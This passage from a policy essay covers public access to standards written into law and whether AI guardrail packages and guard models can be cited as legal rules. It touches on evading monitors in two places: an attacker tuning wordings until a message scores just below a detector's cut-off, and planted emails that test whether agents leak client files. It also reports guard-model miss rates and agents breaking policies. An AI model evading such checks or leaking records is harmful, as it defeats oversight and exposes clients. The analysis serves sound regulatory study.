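The later cases rest on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, Judge Restrepo (2026) recounts the longest of them, which began in 2013 when ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of their standards. A trial court ordered Public.Resource.Org to stop. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in 2018, and in 2023 it upheld a finding of fair use for 184 standards that governments had directly incorporated into law. The court gave weight to the difference in purpose between the standards bodies, which publish current good practice, and Public.Resource.Org,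 which publishes "only what the law is", including editions that the standards bodies have since replaced.

Fair use is a weaker protection than *Veeck*. The copier has to prove it, and the result depends on the facts of each use and its effect on sales. It also doesn't require the publisher to make anything available. Somebody else has to obtain the text, post it and be ready for a lawsuit, which in Malamud's case lasted ten years.

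In April 2024 UpCodes, a for-profit company, began posting ten ASTM standards for steel and aluminium. Philadelphia had adopted the International Building Code, which names these standards, though the city's own code does not. UpCodes lets anyone with a free account read them and charges for extras such as annotation and AI tools. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that decision.

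Restrepo, writing for the panel, found that three of the four statutory factors favoured UpCodes. The company's purpose was to show people the law, and it displayed the legally adopted edition even though ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards. Technical standards are also largely factual, and facts get less protection. Copying each standard whole was reasonable because the building code had adopted it whole. ASTM objected that UpCodes had also copied "non-mandatory" appendices. The court answered with the example of a standard for steel pipe piles, whose binding text allows the wall to be at most 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness. A builder finds the minimum for a given pipe in a table in the non-mandatory appendix.

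The fourth factor, harm to the market, was inconclusive. The panel decided only that UpCodes would probably win on the evidence so far. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) calls this a preliminary finding, and a fuller record could change it. In a separate suit, a California court found that UpCodes uses free content to attract users and turns some of them into paying customers. Rights-holders also dispute the panel's reasoning. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges mistook the company's stated mission for its actual purpose in copying.

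The panel treated indirect incorporation like direct incorporation, so if a regulation made a software package binding, the same reasoning might apply to the parent manifests and other packages that it pulls in. The panel also warned that it was not approving the copying of every standard the building code "merely referenced", because the wording of the reference determines how much becomes law. A regulator who only recommends the email rule in guidance would therefore gain little from these cases. No American ruling described here covers a text that gives a firm a safe harbour without binding it.

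The opinion is also close to Mendelson's view of who needs access. It lists the residents a building code protects, the officials who enforce it, reporters, and people who want to debate or change the law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* describes the briefs that press groups filed in this case and the earlier one.

### Free access in EU law

European courts have also considered whether a voluntary standard is law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin after the floors and ceilings cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the standard formed part of EU law because it determined whether a product had the presumption of conformity, even though a manufacturer could prove compliance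 in some other way. The Court also stressed that the European Commission starts, manages and monitors the writing of such standards.

Malamud's organisation and an Irish nonprofit, Right to Know, built on that ruling. In 2018 they asked the Commission for four standards, three on chemical hazards in toys and one on testing for nickel released from coated items. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. A lower court upheld the refusal in 2021, noting among other things that people could consult the standards for free in certain libraries.

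The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that decision in *Public.Resource.Org* on 5 March 2024. It accepted that the toy standards were formally voluntary but observed that a firm may find it difficult or even impossible to prove safety another way. Anyone who wants to challenge the presumption must show that the toy fails the standard or that the standard is "not fit for purpose", and can do neither without reading it. The Court therefore held, as Mendelson argues, that the rule of law requires free access to the standards, in particular so that the people a law seeks to protect can check whether others comply with it. It did not decide whether copyright protected the standards, and its order covered documents that the Commission already held.

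An EU directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit. It requires measurement methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) but does not print them. In 2018 a foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the Dutch food and product safety authority to enforce the caps. It objected that the ISO method takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that such compulsory standards bind the public generally only if the EU has published them in its Official Journal. The EU had not published these standards there, and a Rotterdam court then ruled that the foundation did not have to accept the ISO method.

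The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on 21 April 2026. The operative part of *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) holds that people who have had access to the official version of the standards cannot demand a different test on the ground that the standards had not been published. It also requires access to the standards under a system that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must pay for creating that access, especially where someone holds intellectual property rights in the standards.

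The foundation gained the right to read the test, but could no longer replace it. A client whose records had leaked to example.org could end up in the same position if EU law made the email rule compulsory. The client could read the rule and campaign against it, but a court would probably apply it as written. If the rule only gave firms a presumption of conformity, the client could argue that it was unfit for its purpose.

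The comparison is closer for a harmonised standard on agents than for a package. *James Elliott* rested on the standard's legal effect and on the Commission's control over its drafting. A package that an authority picked from a public repository would have legal effect, but the Commission would not have controlled its drafting, and no judgment above covers that combination. Still, it would be odd if weaker official supervision of a rule reduced people's right to read it.

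The foundation could buy cigarettes and have a laboratory measure them, but a client can't have an accountant's email agent tested that way. Even with free access to the cited text, the client couldn't verify compliance without also knowing which version the firm ran, which domains it had listed and what the logs recorded.

### Who pays for the standards

Standards bodies reply that free access would cut off the money that pays for the standards. ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling them, and its subscription package for building codes alone contains more than 2,300 standards. In the toy case, the Commission told the Court of Justice that the European system could not work without paid access, a claim the Court's Advocate General had rejected in her advice to the judges. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected the ruling to require "a full reset" of European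 standardisation, while the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC insisted that copyright remained in place.

The 70% figure covers all of ASTM's standards, and Restrepo noted that the court did not know what share came from standards that governments had written into law. Sales of the individual standards at issue had already dropped sharply once ASTM published newer editions. ASTM showed that some of its subscribers had looked at the free copies, but not that any had cancelled. In the earlier case, the D.C. Circuit observed that ASTM's sales had risen during the years in which Malamud's organisation posted its standards. These facts are fair evidence against a sudden collapse in sales, but weaker evidence about what would happen if every incorporated standard became free and easy to find. The Third Circuit accepted that serious losses could leave the public with fewer or worse standards.

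The European bodies have since moved towards a compromise. In their response to the EU's single-market strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) supported "free readability" of harmonised standards while defending their copyright. They also welcomed the cigarette ruling, which they read as leaving copyright untouched (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have been less accommodating. They sued the Commission in December 2024, arguing that it should have consulted them and separately assessed the public interest in disclosing international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

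EU legislation may settle some of this. At a March hearing, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, said that one aim of reform was to carry out the Court's rulings, which he summarised as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible", according to highlights published by the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). The Commission has now proposed a new regulation on standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that led to the revision and expects open-source communities to benefit. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how private bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

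In the United States, the proposed compromise is the Pro Codes Act. Its basic terms have been that a standards body keeps its copyright in a standard incorporated into law if the public can read the standard online for free. An earlier version fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the fire and electrical codes that many states adopt, supports the 2026 version, but ASME, which publishes the boiler code, opposes it. NFPA has long offered free online viewing, so the condition would require little change, and firmer copyright would help it against companies like UpCodes. EFF has opposed the bill because reading a text on the publisher's website, on the publisher's terms, is much less than being free to copy it.

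The difference between viewing and copying is even larger for software. An official who wants to test the email rule against example.org has to run it, and so does a consumer group that wants to check the official's work. A read-only page showing the Rego file would satisfy "free readability", but they would still have to work out the results by hand.

The funding objection is weak for packages like Microsoft's, because the company gives the text away and earns money from the services around it. The objection is at least as strong for a vendor such as Aguardic as it is for ASTM, because Aguardic sells the rules themselves, as policy packs, by subscription. A regulator that wants to cite such a pack could buy the right to publish it, which is roughly how the Court of Justice divided the costs in the cigarette case.

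### Rule files and guard models

An open licence gives the public most of what Malamud wanted for building codes. Under the MIT licence, anyone may copy the email rule's two files, run them, print them in a newspaper or post an annotated version. This permission covers versions already released, but a maintainer can put later ones under stricter terms, as the software company HashiCorp did with its Terraform tool in 2023. An authority should therefore keep its own copy of whatever it cites.

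Reading the files still takes some skill, but the policy amounts to three conditions that a programmer can explain to a client in a minute. A harder problem is the conflict between the code and its description over example.org. An authority that published both would have to say which one prevails.

An open licence on a guardrail package may not cover the guard model it uses. The package can be little more than code that sends each email to a classifier on the vendor's servers. Everyone can read that code, but the vendor may keep the model's weights, training data and cut-off score private. Microsoft's managed engine in Foundry is a hosted service of this general kind.

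Suppose a classifier scores emails from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to disclose confidential records, and an email that leaked a client's tax return scored 0.62. The firm should have blocked the email if the cut-off was 0.5, but was allowed to send it if the cut-off was 0.7. The client has to know the cut-off to tell whether the firm broke the rule. Like the table of pipe thicknesses in the UpCodes case, the cut-off is a detail outside the main text that determines what the text requires.

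American fair use offers little help here, because it is a defence against copyright claims and the obstacle is secrecy. Malamud could obtain a standard and post it, but nobody outside the vendor has a hosted classifier's weights.

Publishing a classifier's weights would help people find its faults, but it would not give them a written rule. People could run the model on a thousand emails to learn which ones it blocks, then change a word and see whether the result changes. These tests produce a list of cases, but a citizen or a small firm wants to know the rule before sending the next email. The Court of Justice expects people to be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations. A classifier does not meet that test if nobody has written down what it blocks, even if anyone can download it for free.

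The training data would reveal more, since the labelled examples show what the developers meant to forbid. But if the model classifies private emails, the examples may be private too. Developers could instead publish invented examples close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden, with the intended label for each.

A model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fits the open-access view more easily, because it applies a policy written in ordinary prose and its weights are open. A client could read the policy, run the model on the leaked email and read the reasoning it returns, although that reasoning may not reflect what produced the verdict. The policy might forbid sending "sensitive client information", and the model might not flag a client's home address. An authority would have to choose whether the law is the policy's wording or the model's verdicts. The wording is the better choice,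 because people can argue about its meaning in front of a judge. The model would then be one fallible way of applying the law.

Vendors can reasonably object to full disclosure, because an attacker who has a detector's weights and cut-off score can try thousands of wordings in private until one scores just below the cut-off. That is a good reason for a firm to keep some of its defences secret, but it doesn't justify making those defences part of the law. A regulator could cite the readable policy and let firms choose their own detectors.

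### What "reasonably available" would have to mean

US law already has a loose test for access to rules. Federal agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They may incorporate an outside document by reference if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the journal's director approves. In 2012 Strauss and others petitioned the Office of the Federal Register to interpret this as requiring free online access. The office declined in 2014, but it required agencies to summarise the documents they incorporate and explain how they had worked to make them available. Agencies can therefore still incorporate standards that people must pay to read.

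Mendelson counts the people a rule protects as part of the "class of persons affected." If that reading is right, the test for a cited guardrail package would have to be stricter than the one the office applies. The authority would host the exact files it cited, along with every parent manifest and package they depend on, and keep them online for as long as anyone could face a claim under them. Anyone would be allowed to view, copy and run the files without an account. A vendor's website would be a poor substitute because the vendor can close it, as Guardrails AI did with its old registry.

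The authority would also publish a plain statement of what the package forbids, and say whether that statement or the code prevails when they differ. For a guard model, it would add the written policy, the cut-off score, worked examples and the weights. If it could not release the weights, it would give the public a free way to test the same frozen version that firms must use. A vendor that did not agree to this could still sell its classifier, and the authority could still mention it in guidance as one possible tool.

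Meeting these requirements costs little for the email rule, which consists of two short text files. It costs more for a large model, because somebody has to pay for the computers that let the public test it. The requirements would also rule out some closed classifiers that may detect leaks better than any open one. An authority that wants to use those classifiers and keep the law public can require firms to prevent leaks and let each firm choose its own classifier.

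## The case for outcome duties or publicly written checks

A law that tells firms to prevent leaks, and lets each firm choose its own classifier, does not need to cite a guardrail package. Some opponents of citation want the law to state only the required result. Others want the law to specify the check, provided that a public body writes or owns it. On either view, the email rule should have no legal force while Microsoft controls it.

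### The email rule as an outcome duty

Scholars discuss outcome duties under the name of performance-based regulation. The data-protection authority's version might read:

> A firm must ensure that its AI agents do not send a client's records to anyone the client has not authorised to receive them.

Sending a tax return to a stranger at example.org is now a breach by the firm, although the email rule allowed it. Sending the same return to partner@example.net is lawful if the client asked for it, although the email rule blocked it. The firm can use a list of permitted addresses, have a person approve each message, or take the email tool away from the agent. It can also change its method at any time without asking anyone. But it bears the risk that the method fails, and it can't use the version it had installed as a defense.

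The inspector's work changes more than the firm's. If the email rule were binding, an inspector would compare two files with the official copies, confirm that the host runs them before each tool call, and try a few test messages. Under the outcome duty, the inspector would have to find out who received what and whether the client had agreed. Leaks may also be rare. Suppose the authority tolerates one leak in every 10,000 emails. If an agent leaked at exactly that rate, the chance of finding no leaks in 30,000 randomly chosen emails would be about 5% (0.9999<sup>30,000</sup>). To be 95% confident that an agent leaks less often than that, an inspector would have to read about 30,000 emails and find no leaks. An accountant's agent that sends 200 emails a week would take almost three years to send that many.

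In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, law professor Coglianese (2017) warns that performance-based laws can work poorly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. The leak duty has trouble with all three. A leak is hard to define because a client who tells the accountant to "sort it out with the bank" may or may not have authorised sending the bank a full set of accounts. Measuring leaks requires the large sample described above, and monitoring them depends on logs kept by the firm under inspection. Coglianese doesn't reject performance-based regulation, but he notes that the arguments for it remain largely theoretical and wants regulators to compare it with the alternatives case by case.

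The authority could make measurement easier by forbidding any email to an address outside an approved list. But then only a recipient check would satisfy the duty. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* points out that a performance standard has no advantage over a rule requiring a specific method if that method is the only realistic way to comply.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, go further and argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules or even uniform performance tests. (By "guardrail" they mean a fixed legal rule, not software.) A ban on using race as an input, for example, doesn't stop a model from discriminating through postcodes. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for risks, watch for them and keep people in charge throughout, but they accept performance tests for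 narrow tasks, such as a car's AI-assisted braking. Checking an email's recipient is probably narrow enough to qualify, but judging whether its text reveals confidential information is harder to reduce to a standard test.

EU law now contains something close to an outcome duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans placing on the market AI systems that could foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The preamble lists runtime prompt guardrails among possible safeguards, along with data cleaning, refusal training and content filters, but prescribes none of them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Someone still has to decide what counts as the state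 of the art, and providers will naturally point to whatever package their competitors use.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand applied an outcome duty to its whole building industry. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed prescriptions with a performance-based code, in force from January 1993, to encourage cheaper and more inventive construction. The code required houses to keep out moisture that would cause undue dampness or damage.

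A builder could comply by following an "acceptable solution", a ready-made design published by the Building Industry Authority, the government agency in charge of the code. For moisture, these designs covered only generic materials such as timber weatherboards, brick veneer and stucco, according to *A Verification Method for Prevention of Penetration of Moisture* (2003). Builders could use other systems if the local council or a private certifier was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the systems met the code. According to *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004), the Act didn't require anyone to inspect a building during construction, and councils had to accept the private certifiers' certificates.

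In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean building style became popular in New Zealand, with no eaves and smooth cladding of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the style suited the country badly because wind drove rain into cracks and joints, and builders often left no drainage gap behind the cladding to let the water out. The trapped water rotted the timber frames, which from 1995 were often untreated.

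The rot was inside the walls, so owners couldn't see it. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found little evidence that inspectors, who might have caught the faults earlier, checked walls before the cladding went on. Several people told the group that inspection fees at market rates were too low to allow it. Councils and certifiers lacked the skill to judge new cladding systems and relied on product appraisals, often at face value. The moisture clauses were so vague that inspectors concentrated on structural strength, which had detailed official guidance. Most owners who sued settled out of court, many confidentially, which kept the evidence from everyone else. May adds that developers could choose a lenient district or certifier, and describes the result as a race to the bottom.

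The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. It put repairs and related expenses at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, based on its consensus figure of 42,000 homes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) write in *Weathertight buildings* that many people see the case as the "canonical example" of how not to implement performance-based regulation. But Layton cautions that NZ$11.3 billion is not the net cost of the reform. Converting it to 1991 prices alone reduces it to NZ$5.6 billion, and a full account would also subtract the cost of failures that would have happened under the old rules and the benefits of cheaper building. Layton thinks it is just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm.

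Supporters of outcome duties reply that the duty was sound and the checking failed. As an article in the trade magazine Building Today put it, "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code." May largely agrees. Similar cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, under more prescriptive rules. He thinks New Zealand's old code would probably not have prevented the leaks, but that under it officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. Vancouver's experience suggests he is too generous to prescriptive rules. The city did not suspend most construction with plastered-polystyrene cladding until 1996, three years after trying and failing to fix the problem with revised guidelines. Hunn and colleagues cite an estimate that leaks affected 50,000 apartments there. New Zealand's official inquiries also chose to keep the performance-based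 approach.

This reply shows that the code's wording was not at fault, but it is a weaker defence of outcome duties as a policy, because they depend so heavily on checking. An inspector with a ruler can confirm that a wall has a drainage gap of the required width, but deciding whether an unfamiliar wall will stay dry takes an expert, and New Zealand didn't pay for enough of them. Hunn and colleagues recommended more prescriptive acceptable solutions, accredited or audited appraisers, and a public register of approved products. An authority that followed the same advice for AI agents would list approved guardrail packages.

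The comparison with agents fits some parts of the story better than others. An email leaves a copy, so an authority that required firms to keep logs could search them with software and find leaks much sooner than a homeowner finds rot. But a disclosure can't be repaired the way a rotten wall can, and attackers, unlike rain, adapt to defences. The closest parallel is with the appraisals. A certifier who couldn't judge a cladding system relied on its paperwork, and an inspector who can't judge a guard model may rely on the vendor's test results.

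American meat inspection, which May also describes, combines duties about method with duties about results. Since 1997, processors have had to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits for each, and monitor them. Government inspectors then test samples for *Salmonella* against an enforceable standard. For an email agent, the firm might treat the moment before each tool call as such a point and log every decision there. The authority could then plant emails telling the agent to forward a fake client file. Such tests would reveal weaknesses sooner than waiting for real leaks would. But somebody has to act on the results. A ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001, and inspectors took no action before the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat in the summer of 2002.

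### Common specifications in the EU

EU law already allows a public body to write the detailed rules if the standards bodies don't produce adequate ones. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" for high-risk systems and general-purpose models if two conditions are met. First, it has asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and they have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or done too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, no suitable standard appears in the Official Journal, and none is expected within a reasonable time.

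A system that meets a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows a provider to use a different technical solution but requires it to justify the choice. If a harmonised standard arrives later, the Commission repeals the common specification. A common specification could therefore require agents in high-risk systems to check recipients before sending email, and the Commission would control the wording and any changes. But the specification could still be a page of prose, which each firm or vendor would have to turn into code, perhaps repeating the example.org mistake.

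The Digital Omnibus amended the articles on either side of Article 41 but not Article 41 itself. Its preamble cites delays to standards and common specifications as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and calls on the Commission to have such aids ready in good time. Yet MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that the Commission had no current plans to write common specifications. The Article 41 power to write them serves mainly as a threat against slow standards bodies.

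In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren suggests a smaller public role. The Commission's AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would write templates that firms could use when buying agents, covering things like logging and how agents identify themselves. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wants practical pilots before anyone writes standards into law.

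### The US government's desktop settings

The closest precedent for public, machine-readable rules is the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, a common set of security settings for the US government's own computers that covered matters such as password length and firewall rules. In March 2007 OMB told federal agencies that used Windows XP or Vista to adopt the settings by 1 February 2008.

NIST published them in the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a family of open formats for security rules. Under SCAP, one file contains the rule, such as a minimum password length of twelve characters. Another specifies where Windows stores the current value and how a scanning program should compare it with the required one. The scanner then reports a pass or a fail. Agencies could buy scanners from competing companies and run the same rules on all of them. Accredited laboratories tested the scanners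 before NIST validated them.

The officials who wrote the content drew on an Air Force configuration and Microsoft's own security guides, with help from the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency. NIST also distributed images of fully configured machines, so that agencies and software suppliers could see what the settings would break before applying them to computers in use. It then issued revised versions of the settings and the checking files.

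Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in March 2010 that none of the 24 major agencies had applied every setting to all the computers concerned. One obstacle was that some older applications stopped working under the new settings. A scan could show an agency which settings were missing, but its staff still had to fix the applications or justify an exception.

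The content also became outdated along with the operating system it covered. A successor, the United States Government Configuration Baseline, covered Windows 7 in 2010 but was not extended to later versions of Windows. SCAP lasted longer, and the Defense Department kept publishing configuration guides in the format. The nonprofit MITRE had used government funding to manage the language that tells scanners what to look for. In 2015, the Center for Internet Security, a private nonprofit that publishes its own security benchmarks, took over that language.

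This is good evidence that a government can write executable checks, test them and have rival products run them. It is weaker evidence about regulating private firms, because the government was setting rules for machines it owned. The task was also easier than writing checks for AI agents, because one company made the operating system and a test for a twelve-character password is the same everywhere, whereas the list of people who may receive a client's records differs from firm to firm.

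Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a public tool for testing AI systems, in 2022. It released the tool as open source in 2023 through a foundation whose leading members include Microsoft, Google and IBM. Companies use AI Verify voluntarily, and it reports results without setting a legal pass mark, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a public check becomes binding.

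### Staff, speed and small firms

An authority that writes its own checks needs engineers for as long as the checks are in force. An outcome duty can be written in a single sentence, but enforcing it requires investigators who can judge many different methods. May found the literature divided on which approach costs a government more. With thousands of firms using similar email agents, a central team would probably need fewer skilled people than a capable inspectorate, because it would do the hard work once for all of them. Neither will be easy to staff. The Digital Omnibus says that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts, but leaves the funding to the ordinary budget process.

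Outcome duties cover new attacks sooner than public checks do. If someone finds a way round recipient checks, every firm already has a duty to deal with it, whereas a public check remains out of date until officials revise it. The federal desktop settings needed updating only when Windows changed, and even that proved hard to sustain. But courts may take years to settle what an outcome duty requires of firms.

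Small firms would probably prefer the public check. A two-person accountancy can install a free file and supply its own list of clients' addresses, though it may need to pay someone to connect the file to its agent. It has little chance of designing its own defence or proving statistically that the defence works. May notes that large firms might have an advantage in developing alternative methods, the main attraction of a flexible law.

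The public check is also easier to enforce, at least in the narrow sense that an inspector can confirm it ran. With an outcome duty, the authority will miss many breaches and may have to compensate with heavier fines. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies that use performance standards to consider large penalties where evasion is likely, but a fine large enough to deter a bank could put the accountancy out of business.

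Private packages would remain important under either policy. Most firms with an outcome duty would buy or download a package, because few can build one, and inspectors would learn to recognise the popular ones. Unless the authority examined those packages itself, they could acquire the same unofficial standing as New Zealand's cladding appraisals. A public body that wrote its own recipient check would control the rule, but it would still depend on private developers for the policy engine that runs it, such as OPA, and for the host that stops the email when the engine returns "deny".

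## Whether passing the package's checks shows that the duty is met

An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a firm installed a cited package and that the package ran before every tool call, but the firm may still have failed to do what the law requires. Whoever turned the law into a rule may have left part of it out. The software may miss some actions that break the rule, as the email rule's code does with example.org. Even when the software stops the right action, the person the law protects may still be harmed.

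All of these problems arise with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight. Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants and email the rejections. The agent is probably a high-risk system under the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the postponement of the Act's deadlines did not change what the oversight duty requires.

### Article 14 as an approval step

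The European Commission's *Article 14* page summarizes the article as requiring that high-risk systems allow human oversight. The article's text, which activeMind.legal reprints, also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias), and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system.

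*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, whose authors include staff of a company that builds a policy engine, turns part of this into a rule. The policy returns 1, meaning a violation is certain, if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and the task record contains no human approval. Otherwise it returns 0. The recruitment agent's rejection email would therefore wait until a recruiter clicked "approve".

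Software can check exactly whether an agent has the required confirmation before it acts, which is useful. The rule-based guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026) stopped 338 calls in which customer-service agents tried to change something without the customer's confirmation. A package can also record which account gave the approval and when, and test that the stop button works.

A policy engine can check only part of another requirement in Article 14, which covers remote biometric identification. The article, as DATUREX GmbH reprints it, forbids the user of the system to act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The engine can count approvals from two accounts, but that doesn't show that the second reviewer checked the match instead of simply approving it because the first had. The two people also need "the necessary competence,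 training and authority", which would have to be checked in personnel records.

The log does not show whether the recruiter understood the case. A package could require a typed reason or disable the button for thirty seconds, but these checks would only confirm that the recruiter typed something or waited. Lawyers have no agreed alternative. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough.

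A stricter rule can make the duty harder to meet. If the package requires approval for each of 400 emails in an eight-hour day, the recruiter has 72 seconds for each, with no time for other work. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concedes that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose", and recommends requesting approval selectively. Someone has to decide which actions need approval, and Article 14 doesn't list them.

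### How much of a policy fits into code

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of other policies can be enforced by software. It first reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks and found that 85% contained no verifiable requirement. Most of those gave the agent no safety instructions at all, and the rest set goals such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. A package's high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a firm has met a particular legal duty, because the benchmark doesn't specify what the agent had to do.

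The researchers then examined 126 requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57, but a language model wrote those requirements and a hospital might write different ones. When the enforceable requirements were only in the agents' prompts, the agents broke at least one requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks. Coded checks removed a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

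The other 33 requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One was that an agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could make this enforceable by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but it would deny compensation to a customer who asks for it by writing "you owe me for the hotel". An authority that accepted such a package as evidence that the duty is met would also be accepting the rewritten rule.

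Many rules also depend on facts that differ from firm to firm. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions that 64 software projects give their coding agents. Of 1,127 policies that a computer system could in principle observe, only 26.4% contained everything needed to write a fixed rule. Most of the others required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, as with "do not update dependencies without approval". Instructions for programmers' tools are less formal than legislation, so the percentage may differ for legal rules. But a shared recipient check has the same problem, because each firm supplies its own list, so the maintainer can test only the shared part and has to leave the rest to the firm.

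Kholkar and Ahuja's system used a language model to translate design documents into classifiers. The best model missed many requirements and, in both applications, scored zero at identifying rules about inputs the system should refuse. Security engineers reviewed the resulting policies, and the company deployed them after minimal changes. Such a review is better at catching wrong rules than omitted ones, because reviewers have to think of the omitted rules themselves. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that classifiers that are right about 70% of the time are a useful first line of defence, with people handling the doubtful cases. That is reasonable engineering, but 70% accuracy would be weak evidence of compliance, and the doubtful cases add work for the reviewers on whom Article 14 relies.

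### How often guards miss violations

Even a complete rule may require something that software can't reliably detect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can enforce a daily cap on its transfers exactly, but a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients needs a guard model, which will sometimes make mistakes.

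In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a guard model in simulated workplaces with working databases and tools. They wrote policies in ten families, including limits on amounts, restricted hours, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. They trained the guard on cases from 698 scenarios and tested it on 254 others. Half of the 1,374 test episodes contained a violation. In each of these, the agent used an allowed tool in a way that broke the policy, such as making a transfer above the limit, so a guard couldn't do well just by spotting forbidden tools.

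An agent that had not seen the policy carried out the violation in more than 98% of the episodes designed to produce one. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to 14.8% in scenarios similar to the training ones and 13.2% in less similar ones. With the trained guard, it fell to 8.2% and 7.9%, relative reductions of 44% and 40% from the prompt alone. The forbidden action still went ahead in 56 of 687 violating episodes, and the guard also blocked something in 49 of the 687 harmless episodes.

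The other guards in the experiment made different trade-offs. These are the results for the 1,070 episodes closest to the training scenarios:

| Set-up | Violating episodes that got through | Harmless episodes blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt, no guard | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 15.0% | 28.4% |
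| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The comparison with prompting isn't quite equal, because the prompted agent could change its plan while the guards judged fixed proposals. The test policies also came from the same templates as the training policies, so the trained guard may do worse on rules that an authority writes later. When Shang and colleagues tested it on records from a different set of multi-agent systems, it missed 18.8% of violations and blocked something in 12 of 18 harmless runs. Eighteen runs are too few for a reliable rate of false blocks, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a score from one setting will hold in another.

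Guard models for text have similar error rates. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 of them, none their own, on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and on models' replies. The best-balanced guard for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 erred mostly by missing unsafe text, and Google's ShieldGemma by flagging safe text. Three language models decided by majority vote which texts were unsafe, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

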